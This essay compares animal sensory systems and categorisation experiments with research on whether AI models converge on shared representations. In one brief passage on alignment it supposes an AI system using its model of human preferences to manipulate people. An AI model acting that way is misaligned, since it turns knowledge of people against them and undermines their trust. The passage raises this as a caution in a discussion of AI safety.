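# Animal senses and the convergence of AI representations across modalities

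## The question and the terms it needs

Animals have different sense organs, so they differ in which features of their surroundings they can tell apart. Many still sort those surroundings in overlapping ways, such as into obstacles and open space, or food and everything else. Artificial intelligence researchers have found that systems that learn only from pictures and systems that learn only from text can also arrange the same things in partly similar ways. The animal case might suggest that any capable system will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, whatever its sensors or data. Whether that inference is sound depends on several claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

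The cardón, a columnar cactus of the Sonoran Desert, has pale flowers that open early in the evening, when a long-nosed bat comes for the nectar. They stay open for several hours the next morning, when birds and insects, mostly bees, visit (Gutiérrez-Flores, León-de la Luz and colleagues, 2018, *Variation in chromosome number and breeding systems*).

The bat finds the flower partly by echo. In *How Nectar-Feeding Bats Localize their Food*, Gonzalez-Terrazas, Koblitz and colleagues (2016) released five wild bats in a flight cage in almost complete darkness and offered them either a cardón flower or a hollow acrylic hemisphere that returns a conspicuous echo. While searching, the bats made calls about two milliseconds long that swept down from roughly 85 to 52 kilohertz, far above human hearing. Every bat approached both targets, so the hemisphere was enough like a flower to attract them in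 the dark. Each bat made a final burst of calls at the flower, 13 on average, and pushed its head in, but hovered at the hemisphere for a few seconds and turned away. The hemisphere had no scent as well as a different echo, so the experiment doesn't show which difference put the bats off.

A honeybee has three kinds of colour receptor, which respond most strongly to ultraviolet, blue and green light (344, 436 and 544 nanometres), according to *Honeybees (Apis mellifera) Learn Color Discriminations via Differential Conditioning*. Bees also make mistakes. In an experiment by Chittka and Walker, described in *Getting to the start line*, bumblebees landed on Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in preference to a painting of pottery. A flat canvas would presumably sound nothing like a flower to an echolocating bat.

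The contrast is imperfect. *Bees, flowers and UV* (Lunau, Camargo and Ren, 2025) notes that bats are among the flower visitors that can perceive ultraviolet light. Scent also probably draws nectar-feeding bats from farther away than echoes do. Still, the two animals rely on very different signals, and both end up drinking from the same flower. What, if anything, is the same in their brains when they do?

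### The basic terms

A *modality* is a kind of input, such as light, sound, touch, smell or text. Each modality carries some properties of a thing and misses others. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give this example in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* as a limit on their claim.

A *representation* is the internal state that a system produces for an input. In an animal, it is a pattern of nerve activity, which researchers can record only in part. In an AI model, it is usually a long list of numbers, each giving the activity of one artificial neuron. Huh and colleagues write it as a function *f* that assigns each input *x* a vector *f*(*x*), which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

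A *similarity space* is an arrangement of items in which distance stands for how different an animal or model treats them as being. Researchers can calculate this space for a model. One common measure of the similarity of *x* and *y* is the inner product ⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩, which for vectors of a given length is largest when they point in the same direction. Researchers have to infer an animal's similarity space from its behaviour. *Wild bees preferentially visit Rudbeckia flower heads* reports that researchers worked out the colour space of bees from the choices bees made between colours, using mathematical models and multidimensional scaling. Multidimensional scaling places items on a map so that distances fit the measured differences as closely as possible. Two red flowers that look nearly identical to a person may be far apart in a bee's colour space, because one reflects ultraviolet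 light and the other absorbs it.

A *category* is a set of items that an animal or model treats alike for some purpose. Its members need not produce similar sensations. In *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats*, bats heard simulated echoes of virtual objects and correctly classified larger and smaller versions of them, although changing an object's size changes its echo.

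An *abstraction* is a summary that drops detail and keeps what is useful for predicting other things. A metal gear has a huge number of atoms, each with its own position and motion, but you need only one number to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do: the angle through which the gear has turned. "Flower" can be both a category and an abstraction. It picks out a set of things, and it lets an animal that recognizes one of them predict nectar at a certain spot while ignoring most of what distinguishes it from other flowers.

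### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting AI systems to share abstractions because animals do runs as follows.

1. Different senses give different similarity spaces.
2. Animals with different senses nevertheless share some higher-level categories.
3. The structure of the world explains the sharing.
4. AI systems with different sensors or different data will therefore share abstractions too.

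Step 1 has the most direct support of the four steps, from sensory physiology and discrimination tests. Experimenters measure which wavelengths or frequencies a receptor responds to, then test which differences the whole animal can detect. Honeybees, for instance, are best at telling wavelengths apart near 390 and 490 nanometres.

Step 2 needs tests with unfamiliar items. An animal that has learned to respond to a few examples should respond in the same way to new members of the category, including those that share no simple sensory feature with the examples. The experimenter names the category, but the animal may be responding to something simpler. A bumblebee on a painted sunflower, for example, may be reacting only to patches of strong colour. It is also not enough to show that the necessary information reaches the animal. Simon, Bakunowski and colleagues (2021), in *Acoustic traits of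 bat-pollinated flowers compared to flowers of other pollination syndromes*, collected 32,320 echoes from 168 flowers of 12 plant species and trained a neural network to name the species. The network was right 84% of the time from one echo and up to 98% of the time from ten. The echoes therefore contain enough information to tell the species apart, but finding out whether bats do so requires an experiment on bats.

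The third step explains shared categories by the structure of the world itself, but there are other possible explanations. All animals have common ancestors, from whom they may have inherited a way of dividing up the world. They also share needs, as the bat and the bee do in living on nectar. Showing that the world itself is responsible would take comparisons between lineages that reached the same category separately, and a theory of when the world leaves a learner no good alternative. Solid obstacles are a promising case. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, point out that echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all indicate that something is impassable, though they attribute such sharing to overlapping demands on the animals rather than to a single best model of reality. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws a comparison with sharks,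 ichthyosaurs and dolphins, which evolved much the same body shape from very different ancestors. On that view, different minds reach the same abstraction when similar pressures act on them in similar environments, and the agreement can be real but still break down when the pressures or the architecture change.

This dispute affects which AI systems step 4 covers. If the world alone fixes the categories, the step applies to almost any AI system that learns enough about the world. If fixing them also requires a body that can bump into things and starve, the animal evidence applies only to AI systems that face comparable demands, and a program that predicts text faces few of them.

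The most telling evidence on the last step comes from AI systems themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Models that learned from the same data may resemble each other only because they picked up the same quirks of that data. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is more persuasive, and agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is more persuasive still. Even then, the inputs may be less independent than they seem, since people both take photographs and write captions. Such measurements could also support the conclusion even if the animal argument failed, because AI systems might share abstractions for reasons that have nothing to do with bats or bees.

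### What "sharing an abstraction" can mean

Two systems might share an abstraction in any of four senses, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from sliding between them.

The least demanding sense of agreement is *the same grouping of items*, which means that two systems sort a set of items into the same groups. A bat and a bee that both separate open flowers from leaves agree in this sense, even if they use different cues and rank the flowers within the group differently.

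*The same similarity order* is a stricter condition, requiring the systems to match on which items are closer to which. Quanta Magazine uses animal words as an example. Two language models will probably both place "cat" near "dog" and "jellyfish" farther away, but they may differ on whether "dog" is closer to "cat" or "wolf". Such models share coarse structure, meaning the broad groups and how those groups lie relative to each other, but differ in fine structure, the ordering inside a group.

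Two systems have *the same internal code* if the same internal variables carry the same information in both. Two models can agree perfectly on how similar inputs are without sharing a code, because rotating all of a model's vectors together changes the individual numbers but preserves every distance and angle. Researchers therefore often use a looser standard and ask whether a simple transformation turns one code into the other.

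Finally, *the same use in action* concerns what the system does with the abstraction. The bat hovers and puts its head into the cardón flower, and the bee collects from it. Gutiérrez-Flores and colleagues measured 17 features of such flowers for a study of plant evolution. The bat, the bee and the researchers can all pick out the flower, but they use that ability for different purposes. For an AI model, use means how a representation contributes to the model's answers or, in a robot, to its movements.

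Agreement in one sense sometimes guarantees agreement in another, but usually in one direction only. Identical codes give identical similarity orders, but different codes can also give identical similarity orders, as in the rotation example. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that two representations that are similar with respect to a detailed task, such as naming a dog's breed, are also similar with respect to a coarser task whose answer follows from it, such as saying whether the animal is a dog. In the limiting case, the detailed task is to reconstruct the input itself, and similarity there carries over to every task whose answer the input determines. But two systems that match on the coarse task may have discarded quite different details. An animal that locates a flower by its echo and one that locates it by its colour are roughly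 in this position.

In practice, too, equal performance is weak evidence that two models organize their inputs in the same way. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) reports a test of how well simple readouts could recover physical measurements from the internal states of vision models. Readouts from several models were about equally accurate, explaining roughly 55% of the variation. Across 28 pairs of eight models, however, the difference in accuracy had no detectable relation to how closely the two models' similarity patterns matched (a rank correlation of 0.03). CLIP and SigLIP 2 were almost equally accurate, although their patterns scored only 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The paper concedes that some of the agreement in accuracy may be unavoidable when thousands of numbers are reduced to a few measurements.

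Measures of similarity also differ in what they compare. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) distinguishes measures of overall geometry, of the tuning of individual units, and of the information that a linear readout can extract, and warns that they can give different answers about which systems are alike. A rise in one score therefore does not establish convergence in every respect, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) states explicitly. By October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) could list four studies that had applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.

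### Two hypotheses about AI systems

The researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which consists of three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that matters at a distance from it. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds will learn and use approximately the same abstractions.

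The hypothesis allows for minds that lack some abstractions. People who have never encountered snow may have no concept of it, and an observer with no interest in trees may never form a concept of them. The hypothesis concerns what a system uses internally, so two systems could make identical predictions and still fail to support it. The animal argument is relevant mainly to the convergence claim. Even if bats and bees shared an abstraction, that would not show that humans use it too, let alone that human concepts such as justice are natural abstractions.

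The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues is that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They support it with a derivation for an idealized world and with comparisons of vision and language models. Their criterion is similarity order. In their example, if a text model and an image model are aligned, the word "apple" should be about as similar to the word "orange" as a picture of an apple is to a picture of an orange. *Alignment* here means agreement between two systems about which things are similar, and is unrelated to the more familiar use of the word for making an AI system pursue human aims.

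Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. The four senses of sharing may explain part of that split. Few people would be surprised that vision and language models both separate dogs from jellyfish, but it is a much bolder claim that the models are heading for the same complete similarity order.

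### Why the answer matters for AI

People who try to understand an AI system look inside it for concepts they recognize. If the world largely determines which abstractions a capable learner forms, they have reason to expect that the system's concept of a tree or an obstacle will match theirs, and that a method for finding it in one model will work on others. If the abstractions instead depend on each combination of data, architecture and objective, they may have to start over with every model, and might mistake a superficially similar concept for their own.

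*Convergence of abstractions* describes a more ambitious hope for steering AI systems. If the environment largely determines abstractions, a system's model of the world may come to contain an accurate representation of human values, and a comparatively simple mechanism could then make that representation the system's goal. The same page calls this far from a sufficient plan for safety. One difficulty is that a system can have a concept without using it as people would wish. For example, it could predict human preferences very well and use that knowledge to manipulate people.

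*an ontology of representations limits of universality* raises another objection, arguing that convergence need not make AI systems easier to align with human aims. In this view, current systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. Their agreement would then be a poor guide to the abstractions of a system that learned from other instruments, at scales where people have had little practice applying their concepts.

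## How sense organs determine which things seem alike

The light that a petal sends to an eye has its own intensity at every wavelength. A reading every 10 nanometres from 300 to 700 gives 41 numbers, and an eye keeps far fewer. Christenson, Mousavi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals*, set out the standard model. For each type of receptor, multiply the light at each wavelength by the receptor's sensitivity there, then add up the results:

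*Q*ᵢ = ∫ *S*ᵢ(λ) *I*(λ) dλ

Here *I*(λ) is the light at wavelength λ, *S*ᵢ(λ) is the sensitivity of receptor type *i*, and *Q*ᵢ is how much light that type captures. A mouse has two types of colour receptor, so it gets two values of *Q*ᵢ. A person or honeybee gets three, and a zebrafish or fruit fly gets four.

Adding up loses information because a receptor responds to an absorbed photon in the same way whatever the photon's wavelength. A dim light that the receptor absorbs well and a bright light that it absorbs badly can produce the same response. An animal can resolve many of these ambiguities by comparing the responses of its different receptor types, but some remain. *Metamers* are physically different stimuli that produce identical responses in every receptor type the animal has. For people, the right mixture of red and green light is a metamer of pure yellow light. Colour screens rely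 on this to show many colours with only three kinds of light. Their makers tuned them to human vision, so a picture of a flower that looks right to a person may look wrong to a bee.

If two petals produce the same receptor responses, no later stage of the nervous system can tell them apart from those responses alone. The distance between them in that animal's colour space is zero, however much their pigments differ. When an eye reduces 41 numbers describing the light to three responses, the light could change in 38 independent directions without changing any response, although some of those changes would require negative amounts of light.

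*Color constancy in real-world settings* points out that surfaces that match under one light may differ under another, and *The Demands of Geometry on Color Vision* notes that the metamers used in laboratories are rare in natural images. A missing receptor more often shrinks a difference than removes it, but that can still change which things are neighbours.

### Three invented flowers

Suppose that flowers reflect light in just four bands, and that each band has one receptor that reads it perfectly and ignores the others. (Real receptors have broad, overlapping ranges.) Three flowers reflect these fractions of the light:

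| Flower | Ultraviolet | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A human-like eye has no ultraviolet receptor. It reads both A and B as (0.2, 0.6, 0.6), and C as (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). A bee-like eye has no red receptor, so it reads both A and C as (0.8, 0.2, 0.6), and B as (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The straight-line distances are as follows, with a bird-like eye that has all four receptors for comparison:

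| Eye | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bee-like | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Bird-like | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

Flower A is closest to B for the human-like eye and to C for the bee-like eye, so an animal that had found nectar in A would try a different flower next depending on which eye it had. Each eye measures its three bands correctly, and practice with the same three numbers would not remove the difference.

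Some real flowers may benefit from gaps of this kind. *Spectral purity, intensity and dominant wavelength* describes evidence that orchid bees fail to detect the colours of red flowers that absorb ultraviolet and white flowers that reflect it, which gives hummingbirds a food supply that the bees don't share.

### How a generalization test works

A bee cannot tell us which stimuli seem alike to it, but an experimenter can train it to respond to one stimulus and count how often it responds to others. Mammals, birds, fish and insects all extend a learned response to stimuli that are perceptually close to the original, according to *Can squirrel monkeys learn an ABnA grammar?*. More responses to an untrained stimulus therefore suggest that the animal perceives it as closer to the trained one.

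Guerrieri, Schubert and colleagues (2005), in *Perceptual and Neural Olfactory Similarity in Honeybees*, used this method on 2,048 honeybees. A hungry bee sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. The experimenters gave each bee one of 16 odours just before the sugar. After three pairings, most bees extended their tongues to the odour alone. The experimenters then tested each bee with four odours. The 16 odour molecules had six to nine carbon atoms and were aldehydes, ketones or one of two kinds of alcohol. Bees trained on a nine-carbon odour responded to nine-carbon odours in 67% of tests, to eight-carbon odours in 53%, to seven-carbon odours in 31% and to six-carbon odours in 23%. When the researchers mapped all the responses, the map's main axes corresponded to carbon-chain length and chemical group.

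The map is a simplification because the distance between two odours on it is the same in both directions, while the bees' responses sometimes depended on which odour they had been trained on. Bees trained on hexanal, an aldehyde, seldom responded to odours outside its group, whereas bees trained on other odours often responded to hexanal. Most odours showed little or no such asymmetry.

A discrimination test, unlike a generalization test, measures whether an animal can tell two stimuli apart when a reward depends on it. Free-flying bees discriminate these 16 odours well, so the bees that generalized between them could probably tell them apart but treated them as similar.

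### Comparisons between species

Experiments with hummingbirds test what an extra colour receptor adds. In *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020) set up two feeding stations in a Colorado meadow, one with sugar water and one with plain water. A tube containing ultraviolet, blue, green and red lights marked each station with a colour. The researchers kept swapping the stations' positions so that birds could not rely on remembering where the sugar was. They ran 19 experiments and recorded more than 6,000 visits. Thirteen experiments used colours that no single wavelength can produce, such as ultraviolet plus green, which the birds had to tell from plain green or from another mixture. Birds familiar with the task chose the rewarded colour with an estimated probability of 0.83. When the two lights were identical, the estimate was 0.58, which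 was above chance partly because the statistical model did not allow estimates below 0.5.

A person would presumably have seen both lights in the ultraviolet-plus-green test as green, but Stoddard and colleagues did not test people. They used models of the two visual systems to estimate that about 35% of 2,350 plant colours would be of this mixed kind to a hummingbird, compared with 19% to a human. Their experiments show that birds can use the extra distinctions. A generalization test would be needed to find out how heavily those distinctions count when a bird judges whether two flowers are alike.

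However, animals with different receptors can still have much the same similarity space, and smell is the best example. The odour receptor proteins of insects and vertebrates are unrelated, and the two lineages split at least 550 million years ago. Dupuy, Josens and colleagues (2010), in *Calcium imaging in the ant Camponotus fellah reveals a conserved odour-similarity space*, recorded activity in the first odour-processing centre of the ant brain while the ants smelled 11 odours. They measured the distance between the activity patterns for each pair of odours, then compared these distances with published data on honeybees and rats. The ant and rat distances correlated at 0.75 across 36 pairs. The ant and bee distances correlated at 0.43 across 55 pairs, or 0.76 across the 15 pairs for which all five ants had data. On these figures, the ants matched rats about as well as they matched bees.

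Dupuy and colleagues suggest that many receptors with different but overlapping ranges can together preserve the chemical relations between molecules, even if no single receptor has a counterpart in the other species. This would help explain why smell differs from colour. The honeybee genome contains about 163 working odour receptors, so replacing each with a slightly different one may do little harm, whereas an eye with three receptor types has no substitute for a missing band of wavelengths.

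The evidence is thin, though. Only seven of the 79 ants gave usable recordings, and the odours varied mainly in two simple chemical properties, which makes agreement more likely. The comparison was also of neural activity rather than behaviour, and the two correspond only partly. In honeybees, Guerrieri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between neural and behavioural distances.

In behavioural tests, dolphins, chimpanzees and humans partly agree on which shapes look alike. In *How dolphins see the world*, Tomonaga, Uwano and Saito (2014) tested three dolphins, seven chimpanzees and 20 people with nine simple forms, including a circle, a U and an X. The dolphins and chimpanzees looked at one form and then tried to pick it out from a pair, and the researchers treated frequent mistakes as a sign of similarity. The people rated similarity directly. Across the 36 possible pairs, the similarity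 scores had a correlation of 0.67 between dolphins and chimpanzees, 0.47 between chimpanzees and humans, and 0.38 between dolphins and humans. All three species treated the circle and the D-shape as similar, but only the chimpanzees grouped the X with the open-ended U and H. The lower correlations with humans may partly reflect the different task and the smaller shapes that the people saw.

### What echoes and light each leave out

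Animals that rely on different modalities can disagree more sharply about which things seem alike, because the signals carry information about different properties. The calls of the cardón-visiting bats have wavelengths of about 4 to 7 millimetres, roughly ten thousand times those of visible light. Pigments that absorb red or ultraviolet light do not affect echoes, so a printed page and a blank one would sound alike. If the three invented flowers had the same shape and stiffness, their echoes would be identical and the distance between any two would be zero, even for B and C, which every eye in the table tells apart.

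Dolphins can also recognize an object's material, as well as its shape and texture, by echolocation, as Tomonaga and colleagues note. A metal object and a plastic one under the same coat of paint could therefore look identical but return different echoes. In air, each extra 17 centimetres between a bat and its target delays the echo by about a millisecond, so a single call provides information about distance that the colour of a spot of light does not.

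Shape is available to both senses, which leaves room for shared categories. Dolphins can even match objects between vision and echolocation.

### Differences that arise after the receptors

Receptors limit which differences an animal can detect, and later processing determines how much each difference affects what seems alike. If the brain behind the bird-like eye gave ultraviolet half its former weight, the distance from A to B would fall from 0.7 to 0.35, while A and C would stay 0.5 apart. A's nearest neighbour would then be B instead of C, although the eye had not changed.

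Bees appear to give brightness no weight at all when they choose between coloured feeders. Backhaus, Menzel and Kreißl (1987), in *Multidimensional Scaling of Color Similarity in Bees*, trained free-flying honeybees to one of 12 coloured discs and then offered them all 12 without a reward. Six or seven bees learned each colour. The researchers assumed that a bee trained to colour *k* chooses between *i* and *j* according to how far each is from *k*. They took the proportion *p* that favoured *i*, found the point *z* on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it, and set

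*z* = *d*(*k*, *j*) − *d*(*k*, *i*)

An even split gives *z* = 0, which puts the two colours at equal distances from *k*. A split of 84 to 16 gives a *z* of about 1, which puts *j* one unit farther from *k* than the other colour. Combining all the choices gave a distance for every pair of colours.

Two dimensions, corresponding to hue and saturation, were enough to reproduce the distances. Adding the differences on the two dimensions fitted the bees' choices better than straight-line distance did. Earlier studies had found that human colour space has a third dimension, brightness, and follows straight-line distance, but they used different stimuli and methods, so the comparison is loose. The bees' lack of a brightness dimension is not due to a limit in their receptors, because bees flying towards a light can distinguish intensities that differ by only 13.5%.

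Chittka and colleagues (1992) describe a general way to separate receptor responses from later processing in bees, by calculating the responses from measured sensitivities, estimating perceptual distances from the bees' choices, and working out what kind of processing would connect the two. This evidence suggests that later processing can be alike even where the receptors differ. Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014), in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*, report that bees and primates both contrast the signals of different receptors and process colour separately from brightness.

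Learning also affects how well an animal can tell colours apart. *Changing How Biologists View Flowers* models how well honeybees can distinguish two petal colours of one orchid species. The predicted success rate is 50%, no better than guessing, for bees trained on one colour alone. It rises to 81% for bees that see the two colours one after the other, and to 87% for bees that see them side by side.

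Training affects some perceptual distinctions more than others, at least in people. In *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures*, Seiler, Cazzetta and colleagues (2026) asked 152 people to rate the similarity of 20 sounds, each a one-second series of noise bursts. The number of bursts influenced the ratings by far the most. The participants then had to sort the same sounds by rules they could discover only from feedback. In the second half of the task, they were right 86% of the time when the rule concerned the number of bursts, but only 54% when it concerned how the bursts were divided between the first and second halves of the sound. Eleven mice produced a similar perceptual map of the sounds, but their reward had depended on the number of bursts, so training may account for some of the resemblance.

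The effect of need is harder to isolate, because species with different needs usually differ in their receptors and experience too. According to Bosch and colleagues, an animal's goals and means of acting influence its representations, as do its senses. Honeybees allow a comparison within one species. A bee flying towards a light responds to brightness, while a bee looking for food uses the same eyes but ignores brightness over a wide range. One animal may therefore need more than one similarity space for the same stimuli, depending on what it is doing.

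## Categories that animals with different senses share

Step 2 of the argument is that animals with different senses share some categories. Pigeons, apes and honeybees have all extended a category from the examples they were trained on to new ones, but it is often unclear which features they relied on.

### Pigeons and apes sorting photographs

*Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at photographs with people in them, but not for pecking at photographs without people. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* lists similar results for macaques, gorillas and orangutans.

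This kind of sorting can take a lot of practice. In *Pigeons show how meta-control enables decision-making in an ambiguous world*, pigeons learned to pick out cats using one eye and dogs using the other. They needed 142 daily sessions on average, and finished at 87% correct for cats and 88% for dogs.

Species also differ in which categories they can easily tell apart. Roberts and Mazmanian gave pigeons, squirrel monkeys and people three tasks: telling kingfishers from other birds, birds from other animals, and animals from everything else. *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* (Vonk, 2013) reports that the people found all three easy, but the pigeons and monkeys had trouble telling birds from other animals. Psychologists had expected categories at that level, such as "bird" or "dog", to be the easiest for humans to learn.

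Vonk tested four orangutans and a gorilla at the Toronto Zoo. An ape touched a photograph of an animal on a screen, and about three seconds later two more photographs appeared. The ape got a treat for choosing the animal from the same class as the first. After a snake, for example, the right choice might be another reptile rather than a bird. The set had six photographs each of birds, fish, insects, mammals and reptiles. Vonk tried to choose animals that looked different from others in their class, such as a stingray and the head of a blenny. All five apes scored above the 50% expected from guessing, with averages between 53% and 85% depending on the ape and the class.

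The same 30 photographs appeared in every session, however, so only the pairings could be new. During the first six sessions, two orangutans scored about 78% and 74% on new pairings. The other three apes scored 49%, 51% and 59%, which is not reliably better than guessing. Two of those three did much better on pairings they had seen before (82% and 78%). Vonk argues that memory does not explain the results, because no ape was significantly better on old pairings than on new ones. But each score came from only 16 to 44 trials, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect of memory. The evidence that apes grasp a category such as "reptile" therefore comes mainly from two orangutans. As Vonk acknowledges, even they presumably relied on visible features, since the photographs gave them no other information.

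### "Same" and "different" in honeybees

Some categories concern relations between things. In *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, Giurfa (2021) describes how he and his colleagues trained bees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee saw a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc, and then chose between a blue disc and a yellow one inside. The disc that matched the sample had sugar water behind it. The sample varied between visits, so neither colour was always right.

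After 60 trials, the experimenters replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal gratings. The bees chose the grating that matched the sample, although they had never trained on gratings. Bees trained on gratings did the same with colours, and some bees transferred the rule from smells to colours. Other bees learned to choose whichever option differed from the sample. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that bees were right about 75% of the time in these tests.

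A test of matching is stronger evidence of a concept when the new items are unlike the old ones. Pigeons that had learned to match red with red and green with green did reasonably well with yellow and blue, which suggested that they had a concept of matching. But *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they could have responded to the new colours as if they were the old ones. This explanation does not apply to bees that transfer matching from colours to gratings.

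Giurfa concludes that bees have concepts of sameness and difference, because they meet the criteria that researchers apply to vertebrates. But the mechanism may be simple. Some cells in a bee's brain respond up to 50% less to a stimulus it has recently met. In Cope and colleagues' model, this drop means that a second group of cells responds only to new stimuli. These cells inhibit the signal to approach, and training adjusts how strongly they do so. With stronger inhibition, the model avoids whatever is new and so picks the match, while with weaker inhibition it picks the option that differs. The rule transfers to any stimulus because it depends only on novelty.

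If real bees work this way, their concept of "same" is roughly "what I have just met". People can also see that two things in view together are the same. Bees can pick the odd one out of three discs shown together, but Giurfa notes that they might do this by telling one disc from two.

### Right answers from other cues

In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* recounts that he was actually tapping until he noticed unintentional cues from the person testing him. Vonk guarded against this by sitting where she could not see the apes' choices until they had made them. This could not prevent misleading cues in the pictures themselves.

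*Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues, 2021) found such cues in a common test of number. The researchers trained 20 honeybees on white cards showing one to four black shapes. Half the bees found sugar at the cards with more shapes and bitter quinine at the cards with fewer, while the other half learned the reverse. The total black area was the same on every card. When tested with a new shape, the bees still followed the rule in 71% of their choices. Many researchers would have taken this as evidence of a sense of number.

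But cards with more shapes also tended to have a longer total edge, a larger outline around the whole group, and more changes between light and dark. Two control tests separated these cues from number:

- **Equal numbers.** Every card had two shapes, but some cards had more of the other three properties. Bees that relied on number would have had no preference. Instead, about two-thirds of their choices followed the other properties.
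- **Opposed cues.** Cards with two shapes had more of the other properties than cards with three. The bees went against number in 63% of their choices, so a bee trained to pick "more" usually landed on the card with two shapes.

MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine artificial neurons that responded only to light–dark changes. It reproduced results that other researchers had taken as evidence that bees have a sense of number, including the finding that bees rank an empty card lowest in the series.

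Researchers still disagree about whether bees respond to number. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, object that earlier analyses left out the coarse patterns of light and dark fundamental to bee vision. When they included those patterns, they concluded that bees were responding to number rather than light–dark changes. But edge length and outline also varied in the control tests, so ruling out light–dark changes alone does not explain why the bees preferred two shapes to three.

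The cue bees use may depend on the task. In *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line*, 15 bees trained on groups of three shapes later chose between two single rectangles. One rectangle had the same perimeter as the three training shapes combined, but the bees preferred whichever rectangle was on the left, so perimeter did not seem to guide them.

### The experimenter's choice of category

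Even a well-controlled test shows only that an animal can learn a category boundary that the experimenter chose. Pigeons have learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones and malignant breast tissue from benign, but this doesn't show that they divided the world in those ways before training. In *Digital embryos*, researchers trained pigeons on two classes of artificial objects that the birds could never have seen outside the laboratory.

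Training can also create a category. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes experiments in which pigeons learned to give the same response to two kinds of object that looked quite different. When the birds then learned something new about one kind, they applied it to the other. The same happened with "pseudocategories", arbitrary collections of dissimilar items. A pigeon that treats all the members of a group alike may therefore do so because of how it was rewarded, and not because it would have grouped them that way without training.

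Photographs of people differ from other photographs in some way that pigeons can see. But as *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* notes, members of everyday categories look alike in many ways, so an animal may be able to sort them without much abstraction. In Scientific American's *Many Animals Can Think Abstractly*, Vonk says she suspects that different species solve these tasks in different ways.

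Untrained behaviour is better evidence that an animal already has a category. Vonk describes an earlier experiment in which some orangutans learned to choose pictures of unfamiliar primates over other animals within three ten-trial sessions. They may have just liked pictures of primates, but that preference would still require telling primates apart from other animals. She also cites experiments in which Murai and colleagues familiarised infant monkeys, chimpanzees and humans with some items, then measured their preference for something new. The results suggested that all three species spontaneously separate categories such as mammals, furniture and vehicles.

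### Human and monkey brains on the same 92 photographs

Researchers can also look for categories without teaching them by recording brain activity. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, compared how monkeys and humans responded to 92 photographs of faces, bodies and inanimate objects. They studied inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that represents whole objects. Electrodes recorded 674 cells in two monkeys, and in four people a scanner measured changes in blood oxygen in 316 small blocks of tissue. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point, and the people reported colour changes in a small cross, so neither had to sort the photographs.

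For each pair of photographs, the researchers calculated the correlation *r* between the two patterns of activity across all the cells or blocks, and used 1 − *r* as the dissimilarity. The dissimilarity is close to 0 when the patterns rise and fall together and about 1 when they are unrelated. The 92 photographs form 4,186 pairs, so each species had a table of 4,186 dissimilarities. The researchers could compare these tables without matching any monkey cell with a part of a human brain.

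The two tables had a correlation of 0.49, though noise and the different recording methods probably lowered this figure. In both species the main division was between animate and inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed separate groups among the animate ones. Fruit and vegetables were grouped with the inanimate things, so the division did not match the one between living and non-living things.

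Simple image features do not seem to account for the main division. When the researchers ranked all the human dissimilarities from 0 to 100, pairs that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary averaged 36 points higher than pairs on the same side. In early visual cortex, which processes simpler features, the difference was 7 points or less.

Agreement between the species varied greatly within the categories:

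| Photographs compared | Correlation between monkey and human dissimilarities |
|---|---|
| Humans (faces and bodies) | 0.66 |
| All animate things | 0.51 |
| Nonhuman animals (faces and bodies) | 0.35 |
| All faces, human and animal | 0.31 |
| All inanimate things | 0.20 |
| Animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Nonhuman bodies | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |

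Some of the agreement within the broader groups probably comes from smaller groups inside them, such as faces and bodies within the photographs of humans. The three smallest groups had only 12 photographs each, so the study could have missed a weak match. But human faces differed more from one another in the human data than in the monkey data, which fits the idea that each species is especially good at telling its own members apart.

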